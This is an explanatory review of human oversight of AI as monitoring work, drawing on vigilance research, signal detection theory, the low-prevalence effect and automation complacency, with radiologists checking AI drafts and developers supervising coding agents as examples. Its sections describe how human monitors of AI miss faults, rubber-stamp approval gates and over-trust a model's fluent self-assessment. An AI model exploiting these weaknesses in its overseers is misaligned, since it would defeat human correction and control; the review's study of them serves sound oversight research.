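# Human supervision of AI as monitoring work: attention limits and worker satisfaction

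## What supervising an AI system involves, and why people may do it badly

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches an AI system's actions or outputs and has the power to correct or stop it. Hospitals, public agencies, software companies and operators of self-driving cars use it as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity, in which an organisation has to give somebody the job of monitoring the system and the means to intervene. The safeguard depends on that person noticing when something has gone wrong. Critics have argued since the early 1980s, when the machines being monitored ran chemical plants and flew aircraft, that people monitor badly and dislike doing it.

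### Two supervisors

Some software reads chest X-rays and drafts reports for radiologists to check. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave one such tool, Aidoc's First Read, a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review but does not approve a device for sale (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In November Aidoc released a study of the tool covering more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, though the product remains investigational (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Suppose a radiologist uses a tool like this and 99 drafts in 100 are right. The radiologist opens a scan, compares it with the draft, signs, and opens the next one. Signing is nearly always correct, but a bad draft may be a fluent paragraph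 that looks just like a good one and leaves out one finding.

Some software developers supervise several coding agents at once. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in ordinary language and then writes, runs and changes code by itself. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports interviews with 14 people at one research organisation who keep more than two coding-agent sessions going at once; ten of them had done so more than 30 times. The developer has to remember what each agent is working on, answer its questions, and judge code that the developer didn't write. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversaw an agent from the moment they configured it and planned its task until they verified the result, using habits they made up and revised as they went.

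*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of 20 experienced developers, starts from Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which dates to 1970s work on people directing partly autonomous undersea vehicles. The theory broadly fits AI supervision, since a person sets a goal, a machine carries it out, and the person watches and steps in. But the study recruited experienced users, so it provides little evidence about how novices cope with the same load.

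### Before, during and after

Supervisors differ in what they look at and in when they can act. Under an approval requirement, each output waits until a person accepts it, as the radiologist's draft waits for a signature. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution. Under live watching, the system acts unless the person vetoes or changes its next action, and Baum and Laux compare the watcher to a switch. If the supervisor's mind wanders, work that needs approval is delayed, but a system under live watching keeps running, even when it is making mistakes. An older engineering scale of automation places the two arrangements at adjacent levels. Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because the person is necessary under an approval requirement and optional under live watching.

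A gate requires the supervisor to act but can't ensure that they check the AI's output. For example, a radiologist can sign a draft without reading it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate "passed as a matter of routine" provides no oversight.

The third arrangement is reviewing logs afterwards. Someone reads a day's or a week's records, finds the faults, and changes the system's settings, instructions or training to keep them from recurring. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed worked this way, reading a learning assistant's conversations with students once they were over. This kind of review comes too late to stop the outputs it examines from taking effect, but it lets one person supervise a system that acts too fast or too often to watch live. If an office instead holds its decisions until someone has checked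 the whole batch in the evening, the reviewer can still prevent a bad one despite the delay.

One job may combine all of this. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that requests approval before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. People can only set limits on the braking beforehand, for instance by adjusting its sensitivity. A developer may likewise approve one agent's command, check another agent's progress and review last week's failures in one morning.

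### The argument in separate claims

The case against relying on a "human in the loop", a person kept inside an automated process, contains six claims that are usually presented together. Each can be false while others are true.

1. Faults are rare. Organisations hand a task to a machine when the machine does it well, so most of what the supervisor sees is sound. A developer whose agents break something every morning is not in this position.
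2. Attention to rare events fades. Psychologists use the word vigilance for keeping attention on a task for a long time in order to notice rare events, and they call the fall in detection as the watch goes on the vigilance decrement. Somebody who checks for ten minutes between other duties may never reach the point where it sets in.
3. The work is tiring. Judging output that one did not produce takes mental effort, the verification burden. The burden is light if an automatic test can settle the matter in seconds.
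4. The work is dull. That depends on how varied the outputs are, and on whether the machine took over the drudgery or the interesting part.
5. Dissatisfied or inattentive watchers miss faults. For inattention this is close to true by definition. For dissatisfaction it is an empirical matter: a bored professional may go on checking carefully out of pride, and a contented one may trust the machine too much.
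6. A human in the loop therefore protects less than people assume. How much less depends on what they assumed. A reviewer who catches half the faults still removes half of them, and alarms or a second reader may pick up some of the rest.

People may also supervise AI badly for reasons unrelated to attention or morale. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes. It cites a profiling algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An attentive adviser who liked the job could still have let a bad classification through. Failed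 oversight therefore does not by itself confirm the claims about attention or boredom. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) discusses the weaknesses of human oversight but also cites cases in which operators identified automated systems' errors.

### An early statement and a recent revision

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was an early full statement of the argument. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

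Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms would therefore have to do the monitoring, but then someone would have to notice when an alarm was broken. Making the operator keep a written log would not help, since people can write numbers down without taking in what they are. Bainbridge saw a worse problem in asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it did the job better than they did, a task she called impossible. If the computer weighs more factors than the operators can, and does so faster, they cannot follow its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is unclear on what basis operators could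 accept or reject them.

Taking over from an automatic system is also hard, because skill decays without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and he needs the skill when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge also wrote about how the job feels. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She wrote that an operator without the skill to take over has a job that is "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. She added that low job satisfaction leads to problems such as absenteeism, and that high stress leads to errors.

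This part of the case rested on thin evidence: an anecdote, a preliminary study of correlations between control systems and operators' health, and some general findings about stress and satisfaction. The "impossible task" also applies only partly to present-day AI. The radiologist can look at the scan, and the developer can run the program to see whether it works. Neither has to retrace the machine's reasoning to find out that its answer is wrong, although both may have to redo much of the work.

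Bainbridge had noticed this problem too. She cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their load. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* (2026), the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth distinguishes two problems: verification burdens, where there is too much to take in and judge, and vigilance atrophy, where there is too little. Human-factors researchers call the condition behind vigilance atrophy underload, which means having too little to do to stay attentive. The developer with several agents is at risk of verification burdens, and the radiologist with the reliable drafts is at risk of vigilance atrophy.

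Burden and atrophy call for nearly opposite responses. Hallsworth suggests easing the burden by limiting how many systems one person supervises, designing interfaces that structure the checking, and setting aside hours free from overseeing AI. He suggests countering atrophy with more involvement, such as deliberately practising the task that the AI has taken over. A manager who mistakes one problem for the other could make it worse, and Hallsworth thinks the same person may experience both on the same day. The two can also worsen each other, when people too exhausted to catch errors stop caring whether they catch them.

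Hallsworth adds that a language model, unlike the systems in Bainbridge's control rooms, supplies a fluent account of its own work, complete with caveats, so it seems to be checking itself already. A supervisor who believes this relaxes, while one who has learned that the self-assessment is unreliable has to work harder than before, because good prose makes the flaws hard to see. He also imagines a displaced professional who starts to fault the machine out of boredom or ill will, which would produce needless objections rather than missed errors. All this comes from an essay, and its account of radiologists, compliance officers and teachers with too little to do is a forecast about jobs that are only now emerging.

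### Measuring a watcher

Testing the claims requires a way to score a watcher who sorts outputs into faulty and sound. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of faulty outputs that the watcher catches; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the watcher flags as faulty (false alarms). Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are faulty.

A low detection rate has two possible causes. The watcher may be unable to tell good output from bad, or may see the difference well enough and want more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out in detail, separates them. It supposes that every output leaves the watcher with an impression of how suspicious it looks. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary and the two groups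 overlap. The watcher flags whatever passes a certain level of suspicion, the response threshold, which psychologists call the criterion. Lowering it catches more faults and raises more false alarms. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages, however high the threshold. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0; z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the watcher cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A c of 0 puts the threshold midway between the two groups, and a positive c means the watcher tends to let things pass. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective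 Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this scheme to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

In an invented example of how the measures behave, a reviewer receives 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty (a prevalence of 1%). The columns compare the reviewer's early performance with later performance on an identical batch.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
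| Faults missed | 2 | 5 |
| Share of the 990 sound outputs flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Threshold, c | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| All judgements that were right | 94.9% | 98.5% |

For the early batch, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Their difference is d′, and half their sum with the sign reversed is c. For the later batch, the two z values are 0 and −2.326.

Misses have risen from 2 to 5, yet overall accuracy has improved because the reviewer now raises about 40 fewer false alarms and sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would be 99% accurate. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates the general point with two hypothetical people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d′.

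The reviewer's detection rate fell mostly because the threshold moved. The change in threshold alone, with d′ still at 2.49, would have cut detection from 80% to about 53%, while the small loss of sensitivity alone would have cut it only to about 78%. Stanislaw and Todorov note that when factory inspectors catch fewer defects late in a shift, the reason is usually a change in response bias, and that remedies designed for response bias would fail if the problem were sensitivity. Radiology has a remedy aimed at the threshold. After radiologists were found to disagree about the same X-rays partly because their thresholds differed, instructors told them to go through all the images with a low threshold first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

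A higher threshold can be a sensible choice rather than a lapse. The later reviewer misses three more problems but raises some 40 fewer false alarms, which is better overall unless one miss does more harm than about 13 false alarms. That is surely true of a missed tumour, but probably not of a clumsy sentence in a draft.

The measures have their own weaknesses. The formula for d′ assumes that a reviewer's suspicion varies as much among faulty outputs as among sound ones, which Stanislaw and Todorov consider particularly doubtful. When that assumption is false, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity, so a drop from 2.49 to 2.33 is weak evidence that sensitivity fell. The measures are also less reliable when faults are rare. With only ten faults, each catch changes the detection rate by ten percentage points, and a reviewer who catches all ten has no calculable d′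 without a statistical correction. In an ordinary workplace, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed.

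## Laboratory studies of watching for rare signals

Since the Second World War, psychologists have run experiments in which a person looks or listens for a rare signal among many similar events, usually with no intelligent machine involved. Because the experimenters decide when the signals occur, they can count how many the person misses. The results show how attention to rare events fades, but psychologists still disagree about why.

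### Mackworth's clock

The research began with British aircrews who patrolled the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, even though they were well trained and highly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter written with tank crews in mind.

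Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a "Clock Test". A pointer moved around a plain white dial one step a second, and participants had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so between one movement in 100 and one in 150 was a signal. A double jump was easy to see but brief, and a participant whose mind had drifted could not go back and look.

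Over a two-hour watch, participants caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 74% in the second, 73% in the third and 72% in the fourth. Later experiments found the same early decline. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

The share of signals that watchers detect at the start differs a good deal between experiments. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reproduces a 1963 graph of results from three laboratories. One group of watchers began by detecting about 85% of signals and fell by about ten points. The other two groups began around 70% and ended slightly above 50%, so they were missing about 30% of signals even before their performance declined.

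Mackworth also varied the conditions. Participants who watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched again recovered completely. Others had to wait for a telephone message during their two hours. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert in the zone and to expect more signals there, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate add that telling participants how well they were doing could also reduce or remove the decline.

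Shalev concludes that keeping up performance for long periods is "beyond human capacity". The telephone result fits poorly with that, because a few words of encouragement would not restore a capacity that an hour's work had used up. But the watchers probably needed more than to know that the signals mattered, since the danger zone did not help.

### Event rate, memory and faint signals

Researchers after Mackworth changed one feature of the task at a time. The most influential has been the event rate, which is the number of things the watcher has to inspect per minute, whether or not they are signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when events come fast, people detect signals more slowly and less often, and their performance falls more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, because watchers who can predict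 the next event rest briefly between events.

People detect more signals, and their detection stays steadier over time, when the signals are brighter, louder or longer, although lengthening a signal beyond about four seconds doesn't help further. In one experiment with sounds, Corcoran and colleagues turned up the volume halfway through the session, and participants detected more signals from then on.

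*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. How many signals people caught depended mainly on how detectable the signal was at the start, how long the watch lasted, and whether the eyes had to follow movement or adjust to a change. With stationary signals, detection declined only slightly and levelled off after about 35 minutes. Teichner attributed the larger declines with moving signals to tired eyes. He wrote that none of the studies really met his criteria. Few researchers had measured how well people could see the signal before the watch began, and many had averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the period when performance changed fastest.

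In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tested whether relying on memory also affects detection over time, using sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. In one task, every event was a burst of noise and the target was a burst with a tone inside it, so each sound contained all the evidence needed. In the other, every event was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to compare each tone with their memory of the standard one. Hits and false alarms both fell over 45 minutes in all four combinations of task and speed, but sensitivity fell only when listeners had to use memory and the sounds came fast.

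A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues covered 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity declined in the great majority of the conditions, by an average of 0.73 on a standardised scale. The event rate mattered most when people compared physical features such as brightness from memory, or judged symbols with all the necessary evidence in view. In both kinds of task, the predicted loss was near zero at the slowest rates. At the fastest, it reached about 1.0 for the physical comparisons and 0.5 for the symbols. In the other kinds of task, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted loss.

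### Whether sensitivity really falls

The figures from See and colleagues revived a dispute that Klein and Feltmate trace to 1963. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became stricter about what they reported but could distinguish signals from non-signals as well as before. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that this ability, called sensitivity, declined. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of the theory in 1977 and mostly sided with Broadbent. He found that watchers consistently raised their response threshold over time, and that this often accounted for the entire fall in detection. When sensitivity fell significantly, the drop was about 20%.

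Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may be a statistical artefact. A higher threshold for reporting a signal should reduce both detections and false alarms, but many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms to begin with. Suppose a watcher's true false-alarm rate falls from 0.13% to 0.003% while detection falls from 93% to 69%. Those figures fit a constant sensitivity (d′ of 4.5) and a higher threshold. But with only 200 harmless events, the experimenter will probably see no false alarms at either stage, so detection will seem to fall while false alarms stay level, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

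Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a task designed to produce enough false alarms that a decline could be measured. Participants read words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For a second group, they also included lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. Both groups appeared to lose sensitivity when the researchers analyzed every response. When they compared only targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the rise in the threshold for responding remained.

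In a 2017 rebuttal, Fraulini and colleagues argued that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the older research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and compared responses early and late in a session. Late in the session, people were less sensitive, had a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, and had more lapses, in which they failed to respond however strong the signal was. Román-Caballero and colleagues later applied the method to a large existing data set and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses. Klein and Feltmate conclude that false-alarm rates near zero and periods of inattention can both make sensitivity appear to decline when it hasn't, but that this doesn't justify rejecting every reported loss.

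Stanislaw and Todorov warn against remedies that don't match the problem. Lapses of attention add another reason for this warning, since telling people to flag more doubtful cases doesn't help if they miss signals because they aren't looking.

### Missing things because they are rare

Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that vigilance experiments use signals that vanish, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals persist, so a radiologist checking AI drafts might avoid the decline that Mackworth found in people watching a clock. But people who search lasting images have a different problem, which can appear without a long watch.

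People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. Searchers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and about 30% when 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls this the prevalence effect, though many researchers call it the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers looking for road hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

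Rarity can raise misses among people who are neither tired nor bored, because a strict threshold makes sense when almost everything is sound. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, gives the formula for the best threshold, here called β. It says how many times likelier an impression must be to come from a faulty item than from a sound one before the watcher should flag it:

β = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

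When the two kinds of success are equally valuable and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, β depends only on the first bracket. It is 1 at 50% prevalence and 99 at 1%. The threshold c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. The table applies this to a hypothetical watcher who has a constant d′ of 2.5 and tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

| Prevalence | β | Threshold, c | Faults caught | Sound items flagged |
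|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 89% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.1% |

At 1% prevalence, this watcher misses nearly three quarters of the faults with the strict threshold and makes about 8 mistakes in 1,000 items. With the threshold at zero, the watcher would make about 106, almost all of them false alarms. The strict threshold is the right choice only if misses and false alarms are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, β returns to 1 and the watcher should move the threshold back to zero. An organisation that wants this has to persuade the watcher to accept about a hundred false alarms for every nine or so faults caught.

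People searching for rare things may also stop too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes one form of this as a motor habit: after pressing "nothing there" many times in a row, people press it faster, sometimes before they have finished looking. Haste cannot be the whole explanation, because Wolfe's group later tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly, and only one increased detection of rare targets. That change added short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right. It also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also rejects early quitting as the explanation for missed rare targets in moving displays.

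In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most of the misses at low prevalence to mind wandering. If they are right, the sensible caution in the table explains less of the effect than the arithmetic suggests, at least among volunteers with little at stake.

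Time on task can also increase misses more when signals are rare. Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, had people watch dots moving towards an object in the middle of a screen and press a button to deflect any that left its proper path. In one condition half of the relevant dots needed deflecting, and in the other 6% did. In the first block of about two minutes, participants missed 29% of the common targets and 40% of the rare ones. By the last block, after roughly half an hour, misses of common targets had fallen to about 17%, while misses of rare targets had risen to 76%. Each block contained only two rare targets, so the 76% is rough, but the miss rates in the two conditions were clearly different by the fourth block.

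Performance improved when targets were common and deteriorated when they were rare, even though both conditions showed the same number of dots for the same length of time and common targets required far more button presses. General tiredness from staring at a screen therefore does not explain the difference.

### Draining and dull at once

In a 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that watching for rare signals is hard work even when it is boring. They cited studies in which participants in vigilance tasks reported a high workload on a standard questionnaire, mainly because of mental demand and frustration. On stress questionnaires, participants reported less engagement and more distress after the task than before it. Blood flow to the brain also declined as detection did, but not when people looked at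 the same display without having to watch for anything.

Gawron quotes an earlier statement of this view by Warm, Dember and Hancock (1996), who called underload "a myth" and described vigilance tasks as "exacting, capacity-draining assignments". The ratings show that a task can be both monotonous and demanding. Little on the display holds the watcher's attention, so keeping it there takes deliberate effort. But the ratings cannot establish that this effort causes the misses. People might also report working hard if they were kept from thinking about something more interesting.

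Warm and his colleagues favour the view that attention is a limited resource, and that performance falls because watching uses it faster than it recovers. This fits the finding that performance declines more steeply at high event rates and with heavy memory loads. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, object that this account doesn't explain why the decline can begin so quickly, or why a short break or a change of task can restore performance.

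In another group of theories, performance declines because the task demands too little. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, summarise the underload view, in which an unstimulating task lets attention shift elsewhere. In a related account, called mindlessness, people come to respond automatically and stop thinking about what they are doing. The improvement after Mackworth's telephone call and the difference between the busy and quiet conditions with the moving dots both fit these theories. The high workload ratings fit less well, and Sharpe and Tyndall note that mindlessness does not explain declines in complex tasks that nobody can do automatically.

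A third possibility is that attention moves to thoughts that seem more rewarding. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the mind continually weighs the benefits of staying with a task against those of doing something else. On this view, attention is still limited, but people direct it elsewhere rather than run out of it. Thomson and colleagues (2015) proposed a similar theory that includes a kind of fatigue. In their account, keeping out competing thoughts requires control, which weakens over time, so more attention drifts to daydreams. This would explain how dull work can be tiring, because resisting distraction takes effort. Sharpe and Tyndall think the theory still does not explain why lapses are inevitable.

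Watchers may also learn how rare the signals are. Training sessions often present signals frequently because this teaches people efficiently what to look for. Newly trained watchers then expect more signals than the real task provides and report too many. As the watch goes on, they expect fewer signals and their threshold for reporting rises, so both hits and false alarms fall. Craig found strong support for this in a 1978 analysis of 30 studies. Gawron adds that newly trained operators show a larger decline than experienced ones, and that training with realistically few signals reduces it. She also describes a "vicious circle" in which a stricter watcher reports fewer signals, takes that as evidence that there are fewer, and becomes stricter still.

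### Making the task harder, more interesting or better paid

The four explanations imply different effects of changing the task. The entries below are based on the simplest form of each explanation, and its defenders might qualify them.

| Explanation | Task made harder | Task made more interesting | Detection better paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention runs out | Steeper decline | Little help if the work is no lighter | More effort at first, then the same limit |
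| Too little to do | Gentler decline, if the difficulty is engaging | Gentler decline | Little help if the display stays monotonous |
| Other thoughts are more rewarding | Steeper decline, as watching costs more | Gentler decline | Gentler decline |
| The threshold rises | No change unless the watcher's expectations change | No change | More catches and more false alarms |

Experiments on task difficulty seem contradictory partly because researchers added different kinds of difficulty. A faster event rate, which adds more of the same work, usually worsens the decline in performance over time. In a 1963 experiment, Harry Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their performance began to fall from the first signal. But Jack Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored complex displays with 6 to 36 possible signal sources, though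 participants missed many signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls this conflict perplexing. Later work by Warm's group also found that a more demanding mental task could steady performance, but Loeb and colleagues found that this worked only up to a rather low level of demand, after which the decline returned.

These findings are consistent with both exhaustion and boredom. Adding repetitions uses up effort without making the task more engaging, while adding variety may engage the watcher until there is too much to handle. In another test, Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could detect a target automatically. Their performance then remained stable, while performance declined on tasks that still required deliberate effort. This favours effort over automatic responding as the cause of the decline.

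The effect of money has been tested less well than the effect of difficulty. *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats the expected consequences of being right or wrong as one influence on the threshold for reporting a signal, so pay could change what people report without improving how well they watch. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

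Gawron also cites a 1975 experiment in which people performed better under the threat of an electric shock. Feedback can raise performance partly by motivating people, as well as by informing them. In a 1962 experiment, researchers told participants that a flashing light meant they had missed a signal. For some participants, the light flashed when there had been no signal, yet this false feedback prevented the decline in performance about as well as true feedback did. Jane Mackworth later found a weaker effect, in which false feedback raised overall performance, but performance still declined as steeply as it did without any feedback.

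No single explanation accounts for all these findings. A higher threshold explains why false alarms fall along with hits, but not why people sometimes fail to respond to unmistakable signals. Exhaustion explains why fast events and memory load hurt performance, but does not easily explain the effect of the telephone call. Klein and Feltmate expect that several causes usually operate together, in proportions that vary by task, as Broadbent had also concluded.

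### A limit in people or in the tasks they are given

Peter Hancock, one of the psychologists who had called underload a myth, made a different criticism in his 2013 paper *In Search of Vigilance*. He argued that the decrement is partly iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters and designers make people watch displays they did not choose, for signals that mean little to them, and then describe the result as a human failing. This claim is compatible with the workload findings, since watching may be hard work precisely because someone else imposed it.

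Teichner had a similar worry. From his own experience as a participant, he suspected that people care less about each successive session, and that the published results did not separate the effects of practice from those of motivation. Jerison resisted proposals to alter vigilance tasks so that people would raise more false alarms. He thought this would make signal detection theory easier to apply but might remove the features that made the task a test of sustained attention. Hancock makes nearly the opposite complaint, that those features, the emptiness and the long wait, may cause the decline in performance.

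The radar crews are a problem for Hancock's argument. They were looking for submarines that threatened Allied shipping, so the signals mattered, yet the crews missed more of them as time went on. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which rats and jumping spiders also showed a decline, which caffeine reduced in both species. People are therefore unlikely to miss more signals only because they resent an experimenter's instructions, although researchers imposed the animals' tasks too. Dolphins in another study kept detecting sounds for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half of their brain at a time.

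Sharpe and Tyndall argue that biological limits make perfect vigilance theoretically impossible, and that neither training nor willpower can change this. They cite neuroscience findings that perception strengthens and weakens several times a second, and that the brain networks involved in attention fluctuate during a task. They also cite research on people who should be unusually vigilant. Elite soldiers can stay vigilant for longer than most people, and experienced meditators report less mind wandering, but close measurement still finds lapses in both groups. Trained lifeguards became significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, regardless of experience.

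Sharpe and Tyndall's argument is strongest against the claim that people can be perfectly vigilant, which few people make and no employer needs to be true. Employers care how many faults a watcher catches after ten minutes or an hour, and a rhythm lasting a fraction of a second is little help in predicting that. Sharpe and Tyndall also explain the successes of soldiers, meditators and people taking stimulants as better management of attention within a fixed limit. They may be right, but almost any improvement short of perfection could be explained the same way, so it would not count against their theory.

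In a more cautious follow-up, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) say it is an open empirical question whether attention has a fixed ceiling, and suggest that the limit is probably graded and depends on context. They accept that motivation has a real but modest effect, and that caffeine and the drug modafinil can substantially reduce the decline but not eliminate it. They still regard watching an automated system for rare failures as perhaps the worst possible fit for human attention, and expect the problem to grow as AI becomes more reliable.

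Hancock and Sharpe's group would both object to leaving someone in front of a quiet display for hours, but they differ over what to change. Sharpe and his colleagues want shorter watches and machines that take over the routine monitoring. If Hancock is right, the same person might watch well for much longer in a job that offered more purpose and choice than laboratory volunteers have when they watch a clock and press a button.

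## Experiments on monitoring automated machines

People who supervise a machine see how often it is right and may decide to look at it less. Mackworth's volunteers had no such reason to trust the clock, which did no work for them. To study how a machine's reliability affects monitoring, human-factors researchers build simulated cockpits, drone stations and cars in which software does part of the job and occasionally gets it wrong. When people check a system less because it has been reliable, researchers call it automation complacency.

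### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people spent four half-hour sessions on a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

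For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Participants caught about 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when it changed. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes of automatic control. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, add that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without the routine while doing their other tasks.

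People therefore monitored the engine much less well with a steady automated routine than alone. The person and the routine together could still do better than the person alone. If participants caught 33% of the malfunctions that the better routine missed, together they handled about 92% of all malfunctions. With the worse routine, the same calculation gives about 71%, roughly what people managed by hand, so that routine saved them work without making the engine safer.

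In a second experiment, participants had no steering or fuel to manage, and they caught nearly all the failures however the routine behaved. In the clock experiments, by contrast, people with nothing else to do became worse at watching. Participants who also had to steer could see that steering required their input, while the gauges usually needed none. Gouraud and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often once a task was automated. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

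Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a miss does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the one that rarely fails, and even someone who checks at the best possible times will miss some failures that happen between checks. To show that a person checks too little, a researcher has to work out how often they should have checked. This objection is persuasive for very reliable machines, but less so for the participants whose automated routine missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions, since they had good reason to keep checking.

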